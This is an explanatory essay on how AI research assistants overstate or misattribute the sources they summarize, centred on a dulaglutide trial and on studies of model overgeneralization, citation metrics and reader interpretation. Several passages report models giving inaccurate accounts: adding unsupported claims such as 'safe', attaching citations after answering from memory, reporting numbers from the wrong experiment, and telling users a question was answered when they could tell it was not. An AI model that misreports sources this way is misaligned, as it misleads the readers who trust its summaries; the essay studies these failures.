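# How AI research assistants strengthen and distort the sources they summarize

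## What does it mean for a summary to go beyond its source?

An AI research assistant is a program that reads documents and answers a question about them in its own prose, usually with a citation after each claim. Examples include search engines that put a written answer above the links, chatbots that accept an attached paper, and systems that browse many pages before writing a long report. Nearly all of them run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how text continues. The model usually restates its sources instead of copying them, and a restated claim can be broader or firmer than the original. Any change in a claim caused by rewording it can be called paraphrase drift.

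In August 2022 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of dulaglutide, an injected drug that lowers blood sugar, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial randomly assigned 154 participants to 0.75 mg a week, 1.5 mg a week or a placebo (Gujral and Rapaport, 2022, *Pediatric diabetes update*). The investigators concluded that dulaglutide at either dose was "superior to placebo" in improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks, whether or not participants also took metformin or basal insulin (two standard treatments), and that it had no effect on body-mass index. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had language models summarize the trial's abstract and many others. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths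 with type 2 diabetes.

The model's summary has the right drug and patient group, but it omits both doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with placebo and the finding on body-mass index. It also changes the verb from past to present tense and adds two adjectives, one of which, "safe", has no counterpart in the original conclusion.

### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

A quotation repeats the source's words, but it can still mislead by stopping too early. Quoting only "superior to placebo" omits the 26 weeks, just as a rewording could. A paraphrase puts a claim into new words and tries to keep all of it, so a reader could rebuild the original claim from a good paraphrase. A summary shortens the source, so a reader couldn't recover the source from it, but anyone who accepts the source should also accept the summary.

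Omission by itself is therefore not a fault, which makes harmful omissions harder to see. The effect of an omission depends on whether the missing words added a fact or limited one. "No effect on body-mass index" adds a fact, so a summary without it contains less but doesn't claim more. "Through 26 weeks" is a limit. Leaving it out does little harm in a sentence that plainly reports a trial in the past tense ("youths on dulaglutide had better blood sugar control than youths on placebo"), because the result was true for some period. But when the sentence is in the present tense ("dulaglutide improves blood sugar control"), readers assume there is no limit, so the same omission creates an overstatement. Llama's sentence omits the limit and uses the present tense.

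### Four faults that look alike

From the reader's side, a bad citation is a bad citation. The causes differ, though, and so does the work of finding them.

Sometimes the source does not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorts 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, by how much of each is real. Some have no overlap with any actual work. Others attach real authors to papers they never wrote, or carry a valid identifier that opens a different paper, so a reviewer who clicks the link finds a real paper and may check no further. A reader can catch all of these by checking whether a work with the cited title and authors exists. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls references to non-existent documents relatively easy to spot.

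Looking up a citation cannot catch a real source that does not support the sentence citing it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which ranks reference faults in student dissertations by severity and by difficulty of detection, gives this fault its own level. The paper exists and every bibliographic detail is right, so someone has to read the text to find that it does not support the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a related pattern in the numbers reported by AI research agents, which are programs that run experiments and write papers about them. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only 6 had no traceable origin. Weighted to reflect all the claims in the benchmark, the share of misplaced values was 81%. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since an annotator who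 relabeled 20 claims blind agreed with the first labels on only 75%, but every changed label moved towards "real number, wrong place".

A sentence can also match its source perfectly and still be false because the source is wrong. If the dulaglutide investigators had mixed up their treatment groups, even the most careful paraphrase of their conclusion would repeat the error. Wallat and colleagues count this as a wrong answer with a correct citation. The mistake lies in choosing the source or failing to doubt it, so a reader cannot find it by comparing the sentence with the source.

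A summary can also go beyond a real and relevant source by adding a claim to a sentence that the source otherwise supports. The sentence about dulaglutide does this when it calls the drug "effective and safe." That description may be true. A review of the drug class, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, lists dulaglutide as approved by the US Food and Drug Administration from age 10, and regulators do not approve drugs they consider unsafe or useless. But the sentence is not a defensible report of the trial's conclusion. A doctor who follows the citation to find out how safe the drug is will find one study of 154 people in which nausea, vomiting and diarrhea were more common on the drug.

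Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. In one of their examples, a model summarizing a news article about a London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues think such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, much as a good sports reporter brings knowledge of the game. That is reasonable for a news digest, but harder to accept when the addition is followed by a citation, because a reader who checks the source will not find the claim there. In their data, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were also wrong, though the models were far weaker than current ones.

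"Faithful" has a second sense, which causes confusion. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document when composing the answer. A model may instead answer from memory and then attach a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, though such citations can still be accurate. Paraphrase drift concerns faithfulness in the sense used by Maynez and colleagues, which compares only the summary and its source.

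Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, scored models separately on unverifiable claims, overclaiming and false references, and found most of the correlations between these faults close to zero across 15,000 responses. This is weak evidence that the faults are independent, because the models wrote mostly from memory and the overclaiming score measured only how certain the wording sounded and how confident the model was internally, without comparing any sentence with a source. The result does show that a confident tone reveals little about whether a claim checks out.

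### When a passage supports a sentence

All of this depends on the word "support", which needs a definition strict enough that two people applying it get the same answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition, in a framework called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

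A sentence often depends on the ones before it, so the framework first requires a version that can be understood on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until it is spelled out as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". Annotators start by reading the output without the source and deciding whether they understand it, because people who can see the source tend to read vague sentences charitably. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output, and the whole output fails if one detail is unsupported.

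A summary may state what can be inferred from its source. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim about his age, even though it never states his age. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes, if the annotator knows that these films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the figures refer to the same edition. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that such background knowledge varies from person to person, and they had five annotators judge each item.

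A passage supports a sentence if a reader who accepts the passage must accept everything in the sentence. By this test, the dulaglutide abstract does not support the sentence "The drug is safe for youths." The abstract reports more stomach and bowel trouble on the drug than on placebo, and a safety profile in line with that in adults. A sympathetic reader could conclude that the drug is safe, but that conclusion requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit, which the abstract does not contain. A reader could therefore accept every word of the abstract and still decline to call the drug safe.

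The annotation guidelines go beyond this definition by also requiring annotators to reject output that is "misleadingly worded" or lacks important context, even if each part of it follows from the source. The test does not cover whether the output is true or how good the source is.

### Scoring a whole report

Citation recall and citation precision combine judgments about single sentences into a score for a long text. Among sentences that need a citation, citation recall is the share supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they follow. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines both exactly in ALCE, a standard test for systems that cite.

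For recall, a sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it. Otherwise it scores 0, and recall is the average over sentences. For precision, a citation scores 1 if its sentence scored 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Write $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if passage $P$ supports sentence $s$, and 0 if it does not. A citation $c$ from the set $C$ attached to $s$ is irrelevant if and only if

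$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1,$$

that is, if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it. Precision is the average over citations. A made-up report of ten sentences, all of which need a citation, shows how the two come apart.

| Sentences | Citations on each | Do the cited passages support the sentence? | Sentences that count for recall | Citations that count for precision |
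|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 2 | Yes, but only together | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 7 | 3 | Two do so alone; the third is off the subject | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 | No: the passage is the dulaglutide conclusion and the sentence calls the drug safe | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | Nothing to check | 0 of 2 | none |
| All | 11 in total | | 7 of 10, or 70% | 9 of 11, or 82% |

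The two uncited sentences lower recall and leave precision alone. The off-topic citation on sentence 7 does the opposite.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had defined both measures slightly earlier, for human judges, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They require a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt only such things as a system's remarks about itself or questions to the user. Their judges also mark whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. Partial support earns credit only when the citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. For example, one page might cover the effect of cycling on the heart and another its effect on cholesterol.

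Neither score measures how far a paraphrase drifts from its source. Sentence 8 gets a zero, the same as a sentence that cites an unrelated page. Copying scores well. When Gao and colleagues tested returning the top search result word for word and citing it, the citation scores were nearly perfect. ALCE also relies on a verifier, a program that judges whether a passage supports a sentence, so any strengthening the verifier misses counts as support and raises both scores.

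### Scope and strength

A summary can go beyond its source in scope or in strength. Scope is the set of people, conditions, places and times a claim covers, and strength is how firmly the claim holds for the cases it covers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, which lists seven small edits, four that widen scope and three that raise strength. The examples below apply each edit separately to the dulaglutide trial.

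| Edit | Wording the source supports | Restatement | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scope:* population widened | Youths with type 2 diabetes had better blood sugar control on dulaglutide than on placebo | People with type 2 diabetes had better control | Adults, and children under ten |
| *Scope:* domain extended | Blood sugar control improved | Metabolic health improved | Weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, although body-mass index did not respond |
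| *Scope:* quantifier strengthened | About half of the treated youths reached the blood sugar target | The treated youths reached the target | The other half |
| *Scope:* past observation made a standing fact | Dulaglutide was superior to placebo | Dulaglutide is superior to placebo | Patients outside the trial, now and later |
| *Strength:* hedge deleted | Blood sugar tended to rise again after week 26, possibly because the disease progressed | It tended to rise again because the disease progressed | A settled explanation in place of a guess |
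| *Strength:* condition removed | Superior through 26 weeks | Superior | An effect with no end date |
| *Strength:* intensifier added | Superior to placebo | Substantially superior to placebo | A verdict on the size of the effect |

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "may" or "possibly". The trial's main conclusion has none, so the example in the table comes from Gujral and Rapaport's account of the second half-year, when everyone in the trial received the drug. Blood sugar tended to rise again then, which illustrates why the main conclusion specifies 26 weeks.

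Chen and colleagues classify removing a condition as a change in strength because the subject of the claim stays the same. But "through 26 weeks" limits the claim in time, so dropping it plausibly widens what the claim covers. Dropping other conditions doesn't widen the claim. "With or without metformin or basal insulin" means that the result held across treatments, so a summary that omits it is less reassuring but no broader.

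Peters and Chin-Yee call a summary's conclusion an overgeneralization when it is broader than its source's. The most common and least noticeable way to broaden a conclusion is probably to use a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "children like sweets" may mean some, most or all children, and that this vagueness makes generics risky in science. "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in youths" does not specify how many youths. In the trial, 51% of those on the drug got their long-term blood sugar measure below 7%, against 14% on placebo, so a doctor who takes the generic to mean nearly every patient will be wrong about half the time.

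A source's own conclusion may already overgeneralize. The dulaglutide trial admitted only participants with a body-mass index above the 85th percentile for their age and sex, but its concluding sentence refers to youths with type 2 diabetes without mentioning that limit. A summary that repeats this conclusion is faithful to the source's wording but still generalizes somewhat beyond its evidence.

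Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers can tell when one of these edits has made a claim bigger. Three people independently judged 478 pairs of sentences, some with a real edit and some merely reworded, without knowing which was which. The average agreement between two judges was about 0.90 for scope edits and 0.89 for strength edits, and the majority saw the intended change in 246 of 288 cases. But when the edit turned a past observation into a standing fact, the majority saw the change in only 26 of 45 cases. Peters and Chin-Yee treat every such change of tense as a broader claim, so their counts probably include some that many readers would not see as broader.

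Annotators agree much less about ordinary text. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from papers with reports of the same findings in news stories and tweets, and asked annotators with degrees in the relevant fields to label causality, certainty and generality. Agreement beyond chance was about 0.2 for each label, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for Chen and colleagues. The tasks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the concepts seem clear enough when only one thing is changed at a time, but harder to apply to real restatements, which change several.

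Scope and strength can arguably be treated as one axis, because narrowing a claim and hedging it both leave it true in more possible situations. Chen and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues with a theory of calibrated language based on this similarity. Chen and colleagues consider that approach sensible for programs that generate text, but they keep scope and strength separate for checking text because the automatic judges in their tests detected scope edits more readily than strength edits.

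### Changes that fit neither axis

Chen and colleagues do not suggest that their two axes capture every way a summary can go beyond its source. Some of the most consequential changes affect neither what a claim covers nor how firmly it is stated.

The best-known way a summary goes beyond its source is by turning an association into a cause. The dulaglutide investigators assigned treatments at random, so a causal word like "improved" is fair. But Peters and Chin-Yee also reproduce a conclusion that reports only an association. Among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favorable lifestyle factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which ignores the possibility that women with healthier habits also differ in other ways that affect their risk.

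A summary can make a claim stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Wührl and colleagues open with a finding that fathers' conversations about weight correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. This was reported in the news as a claim that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The news version extends the finding from fathers to parents and turns a correlation into a cause, but "could" makes it less certain than the original. A single score for exaggeration would have to offset these changes against each other.

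"Youths with type 2 diabetes should take dulaglutide" turns a finding into advice. Advice depends on costs, side effects and alternatives, and a comparison with placebo doesn't show how a drug compares with the alternatives. Gujral and Rapaport mention two other drugs in the same class that were already approved for young patients. Llama's phrase "treatment option" also slightly suggests a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee count action-guiding statements as overgeneralizations because researchers may have deliberately avoided making a recommendation for lack of evidence.

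A summary can go beyond its source by presenting an opinion as a fact. Before the approval, Gujral and Rapaport predicted that dulaglutide would be popular with young patients because they would need it only once a week. A summary that cites their article and says "dulaglutide is popular with young patients because they need it only once a week" presents two doctors' forecast as a fact about patients, which nobody in the article had measured. Dropping "the authors argue" likewise presents a contested interpretation as fact.

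Omitted limitations are harder to classify, because everything left in the summary can be accurate. Suppose a summary correctly reports that dulaglutide beat placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, but leaves out the side effects and the lack of effect on body-mass index. A reader who accepts the source must accept this summary, so it is fully supported under the bare definition. Rashkin and colleagues would have annotators reject it if the missing context is important, but importance depends on the reader. The body-mass index result matters a lot to a family that knows this class of drugs mainly for weight loss, and hardly at all to someone comparing blood sugar figures across trials.

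A summary can also claim less than its source does. "One trial hints that dulaglutide might help some teenagers with their blood sugar" follows from the abstract and is faithful in the strict sense, but it badly undersells a randomized trial that found a clear difference between the groups. Peters and Chin-Yee count such undergeneralizations separately. The broader term "certainty distortion" covers any rewriting that makes a claim sound more or less certain. People make both errors at similar rates. In the news stories and tweets that Wührl and colleagues examined, 15% of the findings that were certain in the paper were reported as uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones were reported as certain. A system that hedged every sentence would do very well on a test that measures only overstatement, but its readers would learn less than its sources had established.

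## How often do models widen the conclusions of a study?

The dulaglutide summary is one of 4,900 that Peters and Chin-Yee collected from ten language models. Four of the models date from 2023, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight leading journals, four of them general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary, such as *Nature*. They also took 100 full articles on clinical studies and their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which specialists report new research to doctors. The 300 sources produced 4,900 summaries because several models summarized the same texts repeatedly under different instructions and settings.

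Two coders read the claims about results in each text. They marked a text as "generalized" if at least one claim was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement beyond chance of 0.79 to 0.95, compared with about 0.2 in Wührl and colleagues' study. Agreement was probably higher because a verb's tense is easy to identify, while assessing generality in the wider sense takes judgment.

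### A measure that mostly tracks tense

Tense matters more in this coding than the list of three criteria suggests. Peters and Chin-Yee define a generic as a present-tense statement, so any text with a generic also meets the second criterion. In their breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition. When GPT-4 Turbo was simply asked to summarize, both numbers were 41 out of 200, while only 5 summaries added new recommendations.

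The count of overgeneralizations treats mild and serious changes alike. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with", but kept the patient group, the comparison with no surgery and the cautious word "associated". Another abstract concluded that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries and no conventional options "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Each summary counts as one overgeneralization, though a surgeon would probably object only to the second.

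The coding also misses some widening. A summary that changed "was superior in youths" to "was superior in patients" would extend the claim to adults but still count as restricted, because the verb stays in the past tense. And a source with even one present-tense claim already counts as "generalized", so widening its other claims can't raise the count.

### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 abstracts had one when the models received a plain request. The odds ratios come from Peters and Chin-Yee's regression, which also covers the other abstracts and settings. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the summaries were as likely as the abstracts to have a generalized conclusion.

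| Model | Generalized summaries, out of 100 | Odds ratio against the abstracts | Significant, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | 0.9 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 1.3 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 2.3 | No |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 2.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 3.2 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | 2.6 | Yes |
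| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 39 | Yes |

The pooled odds ratio for generalized conclusions is 2, but results vary widely between models. Claude 2 barely changed the share of generalized conclusions, while Llama 3.3 more than quadrupled it. Instructions and settings also affected the results, and most models did worse when asked to be accurate.

The last column labels ChatGPT-4.5's result significant (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's not significant (p = 0.064), although the two models differ by a single summary. ChatGPT-4.5's result also misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis. A result that is not significant doesn't show that a model did no widening. In an abstract-by-abstract comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet widened 22 conclusions and narrowed 2. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that lopsided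 would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. The Claude models did widen conclusions less than most of their rivals, but the paper's statement that their summaries did not differ from the originals seems too favorable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of them. The statement fits Claude 2 much better, since that model widened the conclusions of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13.

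Nearly all the measured widening happened in medicine. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalized, 20 from medical journals and 88 from multidisciplinary ones. Only the four older models summarized the multidisciplinary abstracts. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals gives 88 generalized summaries of these abstracts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for Llama 2 and 86 for Claude 2, all close to the original 88.

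These results don't show that models summarize *Nature* more faithfully than *The Lancet*. Twelve restricted abstracts leave little room for widening, and the coding can't register further widening once a text is in the present tense. The top medical journals already favor the past tense for results, as Peters and Chin-Yee note, so a model that rewrites such an abstract in the present tense usual in explanatory prose will score badly. The study provides very little evidence about whether models widen conclusions in other sciences.

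Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The count rose from 51 to 89 between the two Llama models, which give the cleanest comparison because the researchers used the same kind of interface and the same setting for both. Anthropic's models went from 19 to 31 to 40. OpenAI's rose from 50 for GPT-4 Turbo to 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek had no predecessor in the study. The researchers used the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models on the companies' public websites, with undisclosed settings, and the older models in the table through a programming interface, so some of the change may come from that difference.

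### What an odds ratio of 39 means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. For Llama 3.3 the raw shares are 89% of summaries and 20% of abstracts, so

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.89 / 0.11}{0.20 / 0.80} = \frac{8.09}{0.25} \approx 32.$$

The regression gives an odds ratio of 39 instead of 32 because it links each summary to its own abstract and allows for differences in settings. Llama's summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain a generalized conclusion (89% divided by 20%). They could not have been 39 or 32 times as likely, since multiplying 20% by either number gives more than 100%. Peters and Chin-Yee mistakenly describe the odds ratios as how many "times more likely" a broad conclusion was.

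An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the underlying shares when an event is rare, but the two diverge as the event becomes more common. Broad conclusions are common in this data, so the odds ratios all make the differences look larger than the shares do. The shares are better to quote where they are available.

### The comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries, written by specialists, with 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they stated conclusions, but the models' summaries did. In the figure that news reports repeated most, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

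What an odds ratio of 4.85 means in ordinary terms depends on how often the specialists generalized. If 20% of their summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would have one, or 2.7 times as many. If the specialists' share was 50%, the models' would be about 83%, or 1.7 times as high. "Nearly five times as likely" would be roughly right only if the specialists hardly ever generalized.

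The pooled figure also combines very different results. Four hundred of the 600 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose odds ratios relative to the specialists ranged from about 2 to 6.5, depending on the interface and the run. The odds ratio was 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison leaves out Llama and Claude, the worst and best performers on abstracts.

The comparison sets a high human standard, because *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices or marketing departments, which have reasons to hype results, might do worse. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, rated model-written scientific summaries as 88.9% faithful and human-written plain-language summaries as 61.6% faithful. But the two sets of summaries covered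 different papers and served different readers, the model-written set seems to draw on only ten papers, and the raters were checking for unsupported facts, not overly broad conclusions. People explaining a trial to patients also tend to add background that the paper doesn't contain, which would probably lower their scores on such a test. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and the *Journal Watch* comparison still shows that three models from 2023 to early 2025 generalized more than medical specialists did when summarizing for doctors.

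### "Inaccurate conclusions"

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release for the study, opens with the claim that language models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure comes from one model, Llama 3.3, when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies. With a plain request, the figure was 71% for Llama 3.3 and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

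Calling the broader conclusions "inaccurate" is the bigger problem, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions that were broader than the source's without judging whether they were warranted, and some surely were. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That may well be true of coffee drinkers in general, but checking it would require looking at the rest of the research on coffee, which neither the model nor the coders consulted.

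Newspaper readers will take the press release's phrase "inaccurate conclusions" to mean false ones, but the study includes no estimate of how many were false. The press release therefore overstates its source, much like the summaries it was written to warn about. "Inaccurate" could be defended as meaning inaccurate as a summary, since the paper's standard is faithfulness to the source.

### Models since early 2025

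All ten models are now old. No one appears to have published a repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on models from late 2025 or 2026, so nobody can say whether the rates in the table have gone up or down.

Grawitch describes the one informal retest in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critical essay on the study. He gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the three original instructions and had them summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same generalizations did not reliably appear. The test is anecdotal, as Grawitch says, because it used only one article, and that article is about the danger of generalizing.

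The best evidence on current models measures how well they recognize new research questions, not how often they widen a study's conclusions. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models, whether research questions had already been studied. He took 40 of the questions from papers that a conference had just accepted and that appeared after the models' training. He kept those papers out of the search results, so the right answer was no. Models often cited an earlier paper as if it had nearly answered the question. Zyskind checked 43 claims that a paper either answered the question or differed from it in only one core respect, such as method or setting. In 34 cases, the paper differed in more respects than that.

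One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a study of simulated privacy decisions, but that study tested other privacy settings and used much more of each user's history.

These results suggest that models were still widening the scope of studies in late 2026, since they described papers as covering questions the papers didn't cover. The results don't give a rate comparable to Peters and Chin-Yee's, because Zyskind counted only claims of a near match, not every description of a cited paper, and because a user who asks "has this been done?" invites an answer that overstates how closely earlier work matches the question. The models usually caught the error when asked separately to check the cited papers, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

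Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and compared their separate yes-or-no judgments with their ordinary answers. More capable models judged more accurately, but they also had a larger gap between recognizing that a question was open and plainly telling the user so (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81). This fits the earlier finding that newer models widened conclusions more, although the two studies measured different failures and the match could be a coincidence.

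### Is a generic a mistake?

The main objection to the study is that it faults models for interpreting findings, which summaries are supposed to do. Grawitch argues that abstracts are the most compressed and cautious part of a paper, and that treating their wording as the limit makes any interpretation an error. Readers want a summary to explain what a finding means, and scientists interpret their own findings in discussion sections, often going much further than the models did. On this view, the study measured "textual fidelity" and doesn't show that anyone was misled about the evidence. He adds that Peters and Chin-Yee also go beyond their own narrow comparison when they turn to risks and remedies, as anyone discussing such results must.

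Much of this is right. Writers normally state scientific findings in the present tense, as in "aspirin thins the blood" rather than "aspirin thinned the participants' blood." The effect is also concentrated in medical abstracts, which conventionally use the past tense, and this looks like the mismatch between genres that Grawitch describes.

Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generalizing is essential to science and that generics can make results easier to understand for people who want to know what a finding means for them now. But they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, any departure from the scope of the original is a fault, even if the broader claim is true. Researchers may have had reasons for limiting their conclusions, and a reader of the summary can't tell that they did.

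The *Journal Watch* comparison gives this reply some support, though the reply may look like a definition rather than an argument. The specialists were also writing summaries, for doctors who wanted to know what a trial meant for their patients, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Interpreting a study therefore doesn't seem to require widening its claims. Grawitch answers that a digest for clinicians is a narrow genre, and nobody has run the same comparison with summaries for the general public.

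The citation also matters, because a generic statement that is fair in a textbook drawing on many trials is too broad when it cites a single trial.

### How readers take a generic

Whether the shift to a generic does harm depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

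Each person saw 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles, each in one of three wordings: a bare generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, or a version with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to act on it, for example by reading more or sharing it.

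Across all groups, readers rated conclusions in the past tense as applying less widely than generic ones, by 0.36 points, and hedged conclusions by 0.30. So the changes of tense that Peters and Chin-Yee counted do alter what readers take away, at least on average. Readers rated the past tense 0.05 points more credible than the generic, and hedged versions 0.14 points less credible.

The groups also differed in how they read the same generic. The figures below are differences from laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

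| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" for colleagues can expect them to fill in some of the limits the sentence leaves out, but lay readers will fill in fewer. This makes it harder to defend generic claims in summaries on the grounds that they are normal in science. The convention works best among readers who already know how to qualify such claims, and those readers are not the ones who most need a summary.

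Peters and colleagues then asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

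A model's answers to these survey questions may not match what it does when it summarizes a paper. The DeepSeek result calls for caution because an earlier DeepSeek model was among those that widened conclusions significantly. The differences between human groups are also modest, at less than half a point on a five-point scale. A high rating could mean either that a sentence sounds broad or that the reader believes the broad claim, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions did not fully separate the two.

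### The authors' words or their evidence

So far the standard for a summary has been the source's own text. But a source's conclusion can itself be too broad, as the dulaglutide trial's was, and a faithful summary will repeat the overstatement.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found that abstracts tend to make stronger claims than discussions, contrary to Grawitch's assumption that abstracts are cautious. He gave about 34,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion claimed it. About 14,000 articles received all three ratings, and the others often lacked one of the sections. In six of the eight journals, the discussion's claim was rated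 weakest. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were rated about the same.

The worry is practical, because paywalls often leave an AI system with only the abstract. The system would then read one of the more confident statements of the result and miss the most cautious section. Thelwall's study supports this only indirectly, because the model had the whole article when it rated each section, and Thelwall did not test any summaries. He did not check the ratings against human judgment either, reasoning that how a language model reads the text is what matters here. Grawitch could also reply that a discussion section can state its main result carefully and still speculate freely about what it means.

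Studies of particular fields also find widened conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating AI systems move from a result about the particular model tested to a claim about AI as a class. It gives the made-up example of a test of GPT-4o mini, without a reasoning option or web search, whose abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A summary that repeated that sentence would represent the abstract accurately but badly mislead readers about the experiment.

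In medicine this is called "spin", meaning wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compared how models and human experts interpret cancer trials from abstracts with and without spin. Spin swayed the models more than it swayed clinicians and medical researchers, even though the models could identify it accurately when asked. The models also carried the spin into their plain-language versions, which may still have been faithful to the abstracts' wording.

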